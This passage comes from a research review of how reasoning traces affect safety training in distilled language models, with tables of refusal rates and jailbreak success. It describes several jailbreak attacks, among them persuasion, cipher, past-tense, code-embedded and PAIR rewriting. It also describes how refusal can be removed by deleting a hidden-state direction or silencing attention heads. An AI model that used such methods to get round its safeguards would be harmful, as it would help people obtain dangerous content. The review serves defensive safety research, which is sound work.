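But Qwen3-14B also got worse at programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter student kept its programming score but fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500. Even if both students had started to skip their reasoning on ordinary problems, that wouldn't explain why one got worse only at programming and the other only at mathematics.

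The 7-billion-parameter student may have failed because most of its training text came from harmless examples. The 1,000 refusals are 17 tokens each, or about 17,000 tokens in total, while the 100 harmless examples average about 1,430 tokens, or about 143,000 in total. If every token counts equally, nearly nine tenths of the training was on answering harmless prompts. With short traces, the split is about even. But Qwen3-14B learned to refuse from the same 17,000 tokens, so this imbalance can't be the full explanation.

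Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with STAR-1. They deleted the traces, kept R1's answers, and trained three R1-distilled models and three ordinary chat models under the same settings. The table shows average safety rates over the same four benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
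| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen chat model, 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen chat model, 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama chat model, 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Without the traces, the reasoning models lost 18.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 36.2 points for the smallest model to 5.1 for the Llama model. The chat models did better without traces, gaining an average of 14.3 points over the untrained models, compared with 10.7 with traces.

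The judgment view doesn't easily explain the STAR-1 results for chat models, which scored higher on safety when trained without traces. The traces spell out which rule applies and why, so leaving them out should have made the lesson harder to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that STAR-1's reasoning style disrupts the safety behaviour these models already have. However, they measured safety only on harmful prompts, so the students trained without traces may just have become quicker to refuse. In AIDSAFE, chat models scored higher when trained with traces than on plain answers, but the answers differed as well. The STAR-1 comparison is cleaner because it keeps the answers the same.

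### Does the trace only keep the data in a familiar format?

Another explanation for the STAR-1 results is that models learn better from data in their usual format. Reasoning models did better with traces, and chat models did better without them. If so, the content of a trace may matter less than its presence, which keeps the safety examples in a format the student already uses.

Qwen3-14B, an apparent exception, is a reasoning model that learned to refuse from empty traces, but an empty trace was already part of its format. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that training examples for the non-thinking mode include an empty thinking block to keep the format consistent. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, the models with up to 14 billion parameters acquired both modes from the largest Qwen3 models. So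 Qwen3-14B may only have had to learn to use its non-thinking mode for harmful requests, while the R1-distilled students had to learn a new way of responding.

*ThinkSafe* found the same split between model families. It removed the reasoning traces from the refusals in each student's self-written data but kept them in the harmless examples. The table shows the same safety average as before, which counts harmful responses and over-refusal, so lower is better.

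| Student | Before training | ThinkSafe with traces | ThinkSafe without traces in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Again, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model gained nothing from refusals without traces, the 8-billion-parameter one gained something, and the Qwen3 model did fine. *ThinkSafe* hypothesizes that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilizes the student's reasoning, but says the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

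Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA. Training on the fixed trace left the model's safety rate unchanged at 38.3%. After the student had rewritten the same data in its own words, QLoRA training raised the rate to 98.7%, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. This supports the earlier suspicion that such light training works better on text the student already predicts well.

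This fits the latent-knowledge view. If the student can already recognize harm, the training data only needs to show that it should refuse, in a form it can easily learn. Besides the ten STAR-1 examples described earlier, Xie and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on ten examples from DirectRefusal. These all had the same stock trace, but training on them still raised the average safety rate to 89.3%.

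The format explanation has two problems. First, R1-distilled models are mostly less safe than chat models to begin with, so they may need more help from the trace for reasons unrelated to format. The second problem is more serious. R1's default traces are in exactly the format that R1-distilled students know, and should be close to the students' own style, yet every kind of trace that replaced them worked better. Familiarity may let a student learn from a trace, but what it learns depends on the content, including whether the trace contains hesitation.

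### Reasons in the answer

The two experiments without traces also got different results for the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled student. It gained nothing from the Tsinghua and Huawei data but 33.8 points from STAR-1's. The training settings and tests differed, but so did the answers. Zhang, Loye and colleagues used one fixed sentence, while STAR-1 kept R1's varied answers. Those answers can include reasons, so deleting the trace may leave some reasoning in the training data.

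Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the effect of such reasons when they appear only in the answer. They fine-tuned four base models that had not been instruction-tuned on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They varied the responses to the harmful requests, using a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), an explanation of the danger, or both.

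The Llama model answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on both, and 71% after training on the explanation alone. It complied with 2% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench either way. It also answered more of the harmless prompts when the explanation named the action, such as counterfeiting money (80%), than when it referred only to "this kind of behavior" (66%). For Mistral, the figures were 83% and 69%. However, both models complied with more harmful requests when the explanation named the action, by one to five percentage points depending on the model and benchmark.

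This is better evidence for the judgment view than anything in the trace experiments. The requests and verdicts stayed the same, and the students that saw why a particular request was harmful refused harmless ones less often. Part of the benefit doesn't come from the reasons, though. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the Llama model's rate of answering harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening seems to encourage a student to react to surface features of the request, even if the opening is unrelated to refusing. The improved prompt's required "Sorry" might have a similar effect.

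### Easy requests may hide the value of good reasoning

None of these safety experiments trained students on detailed traces from a different request, which would test whether a trace must be relevant to help. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this for arithmetic in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems that need up to 15 operations, pairing each problem and its correct answer with the trace of an unrelated problem.

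The models never produced a valid trace, but they answered 82% of new problems of the familiar length correctly. They got nearly every problem with up to four operations right, but only about 20% of those with 15. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, they did hardly better than a program that always answers zero, while models trained on the right traces scored between 58% and 83%. Shuffling the tokens in 10% of the trace sentences left accuracy almost unchanged, even on the longest problems, but shuffling 30% roughly halved accuracy on those problems.

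Safety may work in a similar way. The AdvBench questions in the Tsinghua and Huawei study are plainly harmful once the jailbreak wording is removed, so the student can probably recognize them in a step or two, even with a checklist that has some wrong entries. Relevant reasoning might matter much more for requests whose harm depends on several facts together. Researchers could easily adapt Puduppully and colleagues' method to check this by swapping the traces among the harmful requests in a dataset like STAR-1, keeping the answers in place, and testing the students on both kinds of request.

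## Whether the visible reasoning decides the refusal

A student model that deliberates should sometimes change its decision about whether to refuse because of what it writes. It might start by treating a request as a chemistry question, notice while reasoning that the user wants to hurt someone, and refuse. If this never happens, the trace is only a commentary on a choice the model has already made. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a June 2026 Princeton study, looked for such changes in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and found few. It used 2,500 harmful prompts worded to get past refusals and several thousand harmless ones of the kind models tend to refuse by mistake. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

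### Predicting the outcome at the first token

At every token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something off this list. To predict refusal, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

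Here $h$ is the hidden state, and researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples with known outcomes. The Princeton researchers fitted such a probe to the hidden state at the first token of the trace, when the model has read the whole prompt but written almost nothing. They then tested it on prompts they hadn't used to fit it.

They scored the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and prompt set, and 0.90 to 0.97 when the researchers pooled harmful and harmless prompts. The pooled figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe that only detected harmful topics would also do fairly well on the pooled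 prompts.

A probe given only the identity of the first token the model wrote was nearly useless, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 on the pooled prompts, presumably because a model tends to start its traces with the same word whatever comes next. Probes at earlier positions did poorly through most of the prompt and then improved sharply near its end, so the signal seems to form as the model finishes processing the prompt.

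The researchers also measured how far apart the hidden states of refusing and complying traces were, relative to the spread within each group. In all four models, the two groups were well separated at the start of the trace, much closer together in the middle, and well separated again at the end. Two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, showed the same pattern.

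### How soon the outcome settles

Next, the researchers tested how much of a trace it takes to fix the answer. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight responses are refusals, the continuation variance for that cut is

$$4q(1-q).$$

Four refusals out of eight give $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, the maximum. Seven out of eight give $4 \times 0.875 \times 0.125 \approx 0.44$, and eight out of eight give 0. A model with a 50% chance of refusing in each response would average 0.875, since eight responses often don't split evenly.

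Every model's value was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace and fell further after that. The study concludes that the rest of the trace mostly continues in a direction the model has already set.

I̶t is worth being careful about what 0.2 allows.

An average just under 0.2 could mean that the responses from nearly every cut almost always agree, or that more than a fifth of the cuts still have even odds of either outcome while the rest are fully settled. The first fifth of a long trace may also hold several sentences, so an outcome that is settled by then was not necessarily settled before the model started writing. The model also apparently answers straight from the shortened trace. If so, agreement among the eight responses doesn't show that the remaining four fifths would have led to the same answer.

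Another test in the same study suggests that the visible reasoning sometimes affects whether a model refuses. When the researchers let the models use more of the trace, three of the four generally complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

The researchers also compared 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones when it used thinking, which is evidence against the idea that thinking improves judgment. But thinking changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts, a sizeable effect that counts against the claim that the visible reasoning decides nothing.

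### Apparent changes of mind

Traces often read as if the model were wavering. To test whether this matters, the Princeton researchers sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral, and each sentence was given the majority label. All three models agreed on 64.4% of sentences and gave three different labels to 1.3%.

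A swing is a passage where the trace shifts from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. For each swing, the researchers cut the trace once before the passage and once after it, and sampled 100 final responses from each cut. Suppose a trace leans towards refusal until a passage about the user possibly being a novelist shifts it towards compliance. If 60 of the 100 responses from the first cut are refusals and only 25 from the second are, the passage has lowered the refusal rate by 35 percentage points, which matches the shift in the trace. If the counts are 98 and 97, the passage has had no measurable effect.

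Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing. Of the swings, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of swings came when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of responses before the swing had the same outcome.

These figures probably understate how much the visible reasoning affects refusals. If the model already refuses 98% of the time, a passage in favor of refusal can raise that rate by at most 2 points, so it counts as ineffective, the same as a passage in favor of compliance that doesn't change the response. With 100 responses in each group, a shift from a 50% refusal rate must also be about 14 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

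Of the swings that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% pushed in the stated direction. So the models can act on what they write, but they rarely do, with one effective swing for every five to eleven traces.

### Outside traces, own traces and deliberation

The study then repeated these measurements on versions of the four models with different kinds of safety training. STAR-1 and SafeKey use traces that the student did not generate, and SafeKey adds training on the key sentence where a trace turns towards a safe answer. ThinkSafe and STAIR use the student's own traces, with STAIR training the model on preferences among its own reasoning paths.

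Training students on outside traces made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11 on average. The students' traces also had fewer swings overall, but about as many effective ones. Training students on their own traces left this predictability intact and reduced both total and effective swings.

Distillation from a teacher does somewhat better than self-training in this comparison, since a larger share of the remaining swings were effective. The judgment view would roughly predict this. But the number of effective swings didn't grow, and a less predictable outcome doesn't necessarily reflect more careful consideration. A student's choice would also be harder to predict from the first token if it depended on how the first sentence happened to come out, as in the R1-distilled models described earlier. No method in the study made any model both safer on harmful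 prompts and more willing to answer harmless ones.

### Why a predictable outcome can still depend on the trace

The Princeton results seem to conflict with the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues, described earlier, that the trace affects compliance. The table shows the size of that effect in each model, measured as the standard deviation of the compliance scores, which can't exceed 0.5.

| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Prompt and trace fixed |
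|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed removes about half of the variation in the R1-distilled students and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B, though that model had little variation to begin with.

The two studies measure different things. A probe at the first token compares prompts with each other. It can't explain why the model refuses a prompt on one attempt and answers it on the next, because the hidden state it reads is nearly identical both times. That difference has to come from what the model writes next.

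Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts, always answers another 30, and refuses the other 40 half the time, depending on the trace. The best possible probe gives the first group a high score, the second a low one and the third something in between. On one attempt per prompt, the model refuses 50 prompts and answers 50, with 20 from the third group in each half. When each refused prompt is paired with each answered one, the probe ranks every pair correctly except the $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ in which both prompts come from the third group, and it gets half of those right by chance. Its AUROC is therefore 0.92, so a score in the middle of the Princeton range is compatible with a trace that decides two prompts in five. The average standard deviation with only the prompt fixed would be $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, close to the figures for the R1-distilled students.

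Whether a model refuses may depend on its reasoning trace even if the outcome is always the same. Similarly, a teacher can predict that a good pupil will get a long division problem right before the pupil starts, but the pupil may still need to write out the working to solve it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found some further evidence that the choice to refuse isn't made in one place. In ordinary chat models, researchers can reliably switch off refusal by deleting a single direction from the hidden states. The same operation made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably, and it typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. In one GPT-OSS-20B example, the trace changed along with the answer. The model originally cited a policy in its trace and refused. After the deletion, it speculated in its trace that the user might be a scientist, and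 it complied.

There is also some doubt about what a successful probe has found. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models logic puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the hidden state just before the trace named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, hardly better than chance. A probe can thus pick up the next few words instead of a decision. But with Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be named.

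Han and colleagues didn't study refusals, but the same thing could be happening at the first token of a safety trace. The Princeton control rules out that the probe is only detecting the word the model has just written, but the probe could still be detecting the sentence the model is about to write. If the hidden state already encodes one of the opening sentences that lead to a refusal, the probe will predict the refusal even though the written sentence causes it.

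### Easy prompts and hard ones

An early decision is not a fault when the case is easy, such as a request for help with a murder. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that how early R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer to ordinary questions depended on difficulty. They probed for the model's final answer throughout the trace, and had another model read the trace so far and report whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the text indicated it. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the probes started near chance and improved roughly in step with the text, particularly in R1.

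Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled student started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, whereas the probe for R1 itself was accurate early on. A small student may therefore need to reason through requests that its teacher can classify at once.

Easy prompts can't fully explain the Princeton results, though. The harmful prompts there were adversarial, and Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of them. The model needed to deliberate on these prompts, but since one can still predict the outcome from the first token, it mostly didn't, or did so without effect.

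### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a different probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from helpful answers to harmless ones, using the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They then applied it to every token of the trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled students, the probe's refusal score rose during the thinking and levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which only close the trace. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

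These closing tokens are nearly the same in every trace, so Yin and colleagues reasoned that the drop must come from information carried over from earlier text. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers fed each head's contribution at the drop into the probe and found that a small minority of heads pushed strongly against refusal. Silencing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

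On this account, the model recognizes the harm and intends to refuse, but loses the intention at the last moment. That would support the latent-knowledge view, because training would only have to prevent the loss. But the probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so it may partly detect harmfulness rather than an intention to refuse. It was also trained only on the last token, which makes its scores in the middle of a trace harder to trust. The plateau could mean that the model still represents the topic as dangerous, much as the self-jailbreaking models did while they complied. The experiment with the heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models did, but it measured only harmful prompts, so it can't rule out a general increase in refusals.

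The cliff and the Princeton probes may conflict less than they seem to. The Princeton probe learned to predict whether the model actually refused, and refusing and complying traces were hardest to tell apart in the middle. That is roughly what one would expect if harmful requests produce much the same recognition of harm in both kinds of trace until the end.

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the trace from the highest score during the thinking, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 is a drop of 0.7. They fine-tuned the two R1-distilled students on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000 from WildJailbreak. The table shows attack success rates, and its last two columns show accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

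| Training data | JailbreakBench, 7B | JailbreakBench, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 32.0% | 38.0% | 19.0% | 45.4% | 42.7% |
| All examples | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% | 41.7% |

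The 700 examples produced most of the full set's safety gain and reduced accuracy less. There is no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples. Xie and colleagues got most of the available safety gain from ten examples, so 700 random ones might have worked about as well.

### Answering with less thought, or more

If the harm comes in during or just after the thinking, skipping the thinking should help. Yin and colleagues found that cutting traces short reduced the drop and increased refusals. Jiang and colleagues had already run a larger version of this test on the R1-distilled models, without any training. They compared normal thinking with three alternatives:

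- No thinking: the trace is empty, and the model has to answer at once.
- Short thinking: the trace is one fixed sentence, in which the model notes the request and adds "I can answer it without thinking much".
- Long thinking: whenever the model tries to stop, the researchers replace the end marker, sometimes with "Wait", until they have done so ten times or the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

Each cell below gives the safety rate on StrongREJECT, then on WildJailbreak.

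| Student size | Normal | None | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
| 7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| 8B | 46.6% / 48.8% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.1% / 70.8% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
| 14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| 32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
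| 70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

Every student was safest with no thinking. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a strong safety instinct, which fits the latent-knowledge view. Part of the gain comes from grading the trace along with the answer, since an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. The responses mentioned earlier, which paired an unsafe trace with a safe answer, could account for about 22 points on StrongREJECT, but they made up only 8.1% of responses on WildJailbreak, far too few to explain the 40-point rise there.

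The comparison also used only harmful prompts. R1-distilled models are trained on few empty traces, so some of them might also have refused harmless requests or given answers with too little detail to be dangerous.

Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the decision is already made before the trace begins, at least in R1-distilled students, since removing the trace reversed the outcome for a large share of prompts. The trace's effect was mostly harmful, though, which is closer to self-jailbreaking than to the careful weighing that the judgment view describes. Length itself is not the problem, since long thinking was also safer than normal thinking for every student.

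The short trace is the most informative of the three because its one sentence leans towards compliance. On StrongREJECT's direct requests, it had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter student, which stayed safe 94.2% of the time. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, it lowered the same student's safety rate to 64.0%, from 89.2% with an empty trace. The 70-billion-parameter student's rate fell by only four points there. The trace's content seems to matter most when a request is hard for the student to judge, and more requests are hard for smaller students.

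## How distilled students handle unseen attacks and languages

An attack can be new to a student in several ways. It may concern a topic missing from the safety data, such as fraud for a student trained only on violence. It may disguise a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way, such as by writing a question about bombs as Python code. It may be in a language that the safety data didn't include. Or it may create a conflict between two rules when the policy doesn't specify which takes priority, as when a user wants a stranger's address to warn them of a threat.

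Disguising a harmful request changes neither the harm nor the rule that applies, so the student only has to identify the actual request. On a new topic, it has to recognize a harm that its safety training did not cover. A new language tests whether its refusals depend on English wording. A conflict with no settled answer probably tests judgment best, because the student has no learned answer to repeat.

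Most studies test only disguised harmful requests, even when they call their attacks "out-of-distribution". *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is an exception. It trains models that locate objects in images to refuse harmful requests, and it withholds whole types of harm from training. Refusal carried over to the withheld types, but unevenly. A model trained only on direct harm refused 73.4% of requests in a bias benchmark. A model trained only on bias refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests in one benchmark but 25.6% in another.

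### What plain refusals leave unused

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, asked whether a refusal-trained model is unable to handle harmful requests in new disguises or fails to use the knowledge it already has. They fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 on 5,000 plainly harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the responses.

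They then tested direct requests and several kinds of disguised ones. Jailbreak Chat uses popular templates from a jailbreak website. The SelfCipher prompt says that the conversation is in cipher and includes examples of harmful answers. Past Tense rewords the request as a question about how people used to do the harmful act, and the persuasion attack adds a respectable reason for asking. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 3.5% of the direct requests and between 45.5% and 92% of the disguised ones.

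Next, Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and counted an attack as a failure if Llama Guard labelled at least one answer safe. With 64 samples, the success rate of Jailbreak Chat fell from 45.5% to 5%, and that of the persuasion attack fell from 92% to 32%. They conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that refusal training doesn't reliably get the model to use it.

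This is a generous test. If a model gives a safe answer with probability $q$ each time, the attack beats all $N$ samples with probability

$$(1-q)^N.$$

For $q = 0.05$ and $N = 64$, that is about 0.04. A model that refused 5% of requests at random, harmful or not, would therefore look almost perfectly safe.

The model seems to have sometimes refused certain prompts and almost never refused others. The persuasion attack succeeded 64% of the time against 8 samples and 32% of the time against 64. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, the success rate against 64 samples would have been $0.64^8$, or about 3%. For the roughly one-third of prompts that got no safe answer in 64 attempts, there is no sign of latent knowledge. Knowing how often the model refuses harmless prompts under the same sampling would help interpret the rest, but the paper doesn't report this.

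### Adding reasoning to the refusals

The paper's remedy keeps the same harmful requests but changes the responses. GPT-4o receives each request with guidelines for working in steps, trying several approaches, reflecting on its progress, scoring the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and reviewing the lowest score before answering. These guidelines don't include rules for specific harms such as fraud or self-harm, as the policies in deliberative alignment do. Two other models filter out responses that don't follow the guidelines or don't refuse the request, and the student trains on the rest without the guidelines in its prompt.

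The table shows attack success rates. PAIR, as before, has another model keep rewriting the request.

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, refusals, best of 64 | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| SelfCipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
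| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR | 96.0% | – | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

The average success rate of the disguised attacks, excluding PAIR, fell by 45 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger. Except against persuasion attacks, a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter reasoning student was about as safe as the best of 64 answers from its refusal-trained counterpart.

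Wang, Qin and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR attacks invented a role or scenario, so they began each prompt with a sentence asking the model to attend to safety even in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate fell to 14% for the smaller reasoning student and 4% for the larger. The same sentence didn't change the rate for the smaller refusal-trained model and lowered it by only ten percentage points for the larger one. The reasoning students could apparently apply advice that wasn't in their training, although the researchers didn't check whether the sentence also made them refuse harmless role-play.

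Reasoning alone did not always protect students from jailbreaks. In a smaller experiment, students trained to reason without reflection or scores complied with 30% of Jailbreak Chat prompts, compared with 31.5% for students trained on plain refusals. Adding reflection and scores lowered this to 11%, and making the answer depend on the lowest score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a student trained with scores but without this final check gave its planned response a safety score of 0.0 and still wrote the harmful response. But on SelfCipher, reasoning without scores cut compliance from 50% to 2.5%.

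The advantage also shrinks when the student has already had safety training, and other methods can protect it better against new disguises. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, guideline-based reasoning lowered the success rate of the persuasion attack only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that act on the model's internal representations, without any reasoning traces, lowered it to 4% and 2%.

### Why both views can claim this result

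One argument for the judgment view is that the students trained on plain requests but could also handle disguised requests, which they had never seen. Unlike plain refusals, the traces showed them how to get from a request to a verdict. The response to the extra sentence about virtual situations also looks like judgment.

A defender of the latent-knowledge view can reply that both kinds of student saw the same harmful requests, and neither was taught about ciphers or past-tense questions. The refusal-trained model could already answer many of the disguised prompts safely, but not reliably. On this view, the student learned the habit of checking from the traces but already had the knowledge it needed from pretraining.

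These accounts are compatible if judgment means reliably using what one knows. They differ on whether the teacher's reasoning contributes anything the student couldn't have written itself. The main experiments can't settle this because GPT-4o wrote all the traces. To find out, one would have to let the student write its own traces under the same guidelines and compare the results.

### Teachers that leave different gaps

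The choice of teacher made a large difference in the same study. When the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter student's compliance rose from 0% to 18% on direct requests and from 44% to 80% under persuasion. Adding guidelines about the user's intent, the model's role, the law and similar matters lowered these figures to 2% and 42%.

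Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, see this as a general weakness of distillation. Teachers may all refuse correctly but reason very differently on the way, so their students resist different attacks, and it is hard to know in advance whose reasoning to copy. Their alternative has the student teach itself:

1. The student responds to a prompt with five safety rules and five rules about helpfulness in its context. For harmful prompts, its trace usually begins with a passage of reasoning that the original model wrote without the rules, and which tends to lead towards compliance.
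2. If the student still doesn't refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and the earlier reasoning may be wrong.
3. A guard model filters the responses. The original model trains on what is left, without the rules or the hint, and the loss skips the flawed opening.
4. The trained model writes the data for the next round.

The main results are from after two rounds on 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The table shows safety rates on CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and embeds it in a coding task, and the average across six jailbreak benchmarks, including CodeChameleon. For the three named teachers, the researchers used the same prompts, rules and filter, but no flawed openings, hints or second round.

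| Training | R1-distilled Qwen 14B, CodeChameleon | Average | Qwen3-14B, CodeChameleon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.9% | 3.8% | 20.8% |
| None, rules in the prompt | 72.8% | 84.4% | 50.3% | 83.8% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 62.5% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 35.2% | 84.2% | 42.5% | 86.2% |
| Teacher GLM-4.5 | 71.7% | 88.7% | 71.7% | 87.2% |
| Teacher DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 88.3% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 91.5% |
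| Teacher Kimi-K2-Thinking | 82.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 89.2% |
| STAR-S | 89.9% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 95.8% |

Both STAR-1 students were safe on every direct request in AdvBench, yet most of their responses to CodeChameleon's disguised requests were harmful. High scores on direct requests are evidently a poor guide to how safely a student handles an unfamiliar disguise. Wu and colleagues train with LoRA, which may put STAR-1 at a disadvantage, as in *ThinkSafe*.

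The figures partly support the argument about teachers. On CodeChameleon, the R1-distilled student's safety rate varied by 17 points depending on the teacher. But the two students trained on DeepSeek's traces had safety rates of 88.3% and 71.4%, so the gaps also depend on the student. Averaged over all six attacks, the results for the three teachers were within about six points of each other.

It is less clear that self-teaching is the remedy. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on rule-guided traces, apparently each model's own, without the flawed openings, hints or extra rounds. The R1-distilled student averaged 81.1%, worse than with any of the three teachers, and Qwen3-14B averaged 87.4%, worse than with two of them. So STAR-S's advantage probably comes from practice at recovering from bad reasoning, and the same practice might also help students trained on an outside teacher's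 traces.

Without any training, putting the rules in the prompt raised both averages from around 21% to 84%. This may be the most informative result, because it shows that these models could already apply safety rules to most of the disguised requests, which fits the latent-knowledge view well. For Qwen3-14B, the prompt helped least on CodeChameleon, where STAR-S added the most, perhaps because the model has to decrypt the request before it can apply any rule.

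STAR-S also raised Qwen3-14B's safety score as a tool-using agent from 41.6% to 71.0% on Agent-SafetyBench, although its training used only single exchanges. The result is promising, but the paper doesn't report how many harmless tasks the agent still completed.

### Safe answers that made students less safe

Training on a safe teacher's answers can make a student model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on these answers, without reasoning traces, and tested them on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Six of the MultiJail languages, including Swahili and Javanese, were not in the training data.

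The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows the students' unsafe-answer rates before training, after training on all the answers, and after training only on the ones another model classified as simple refusals.

| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
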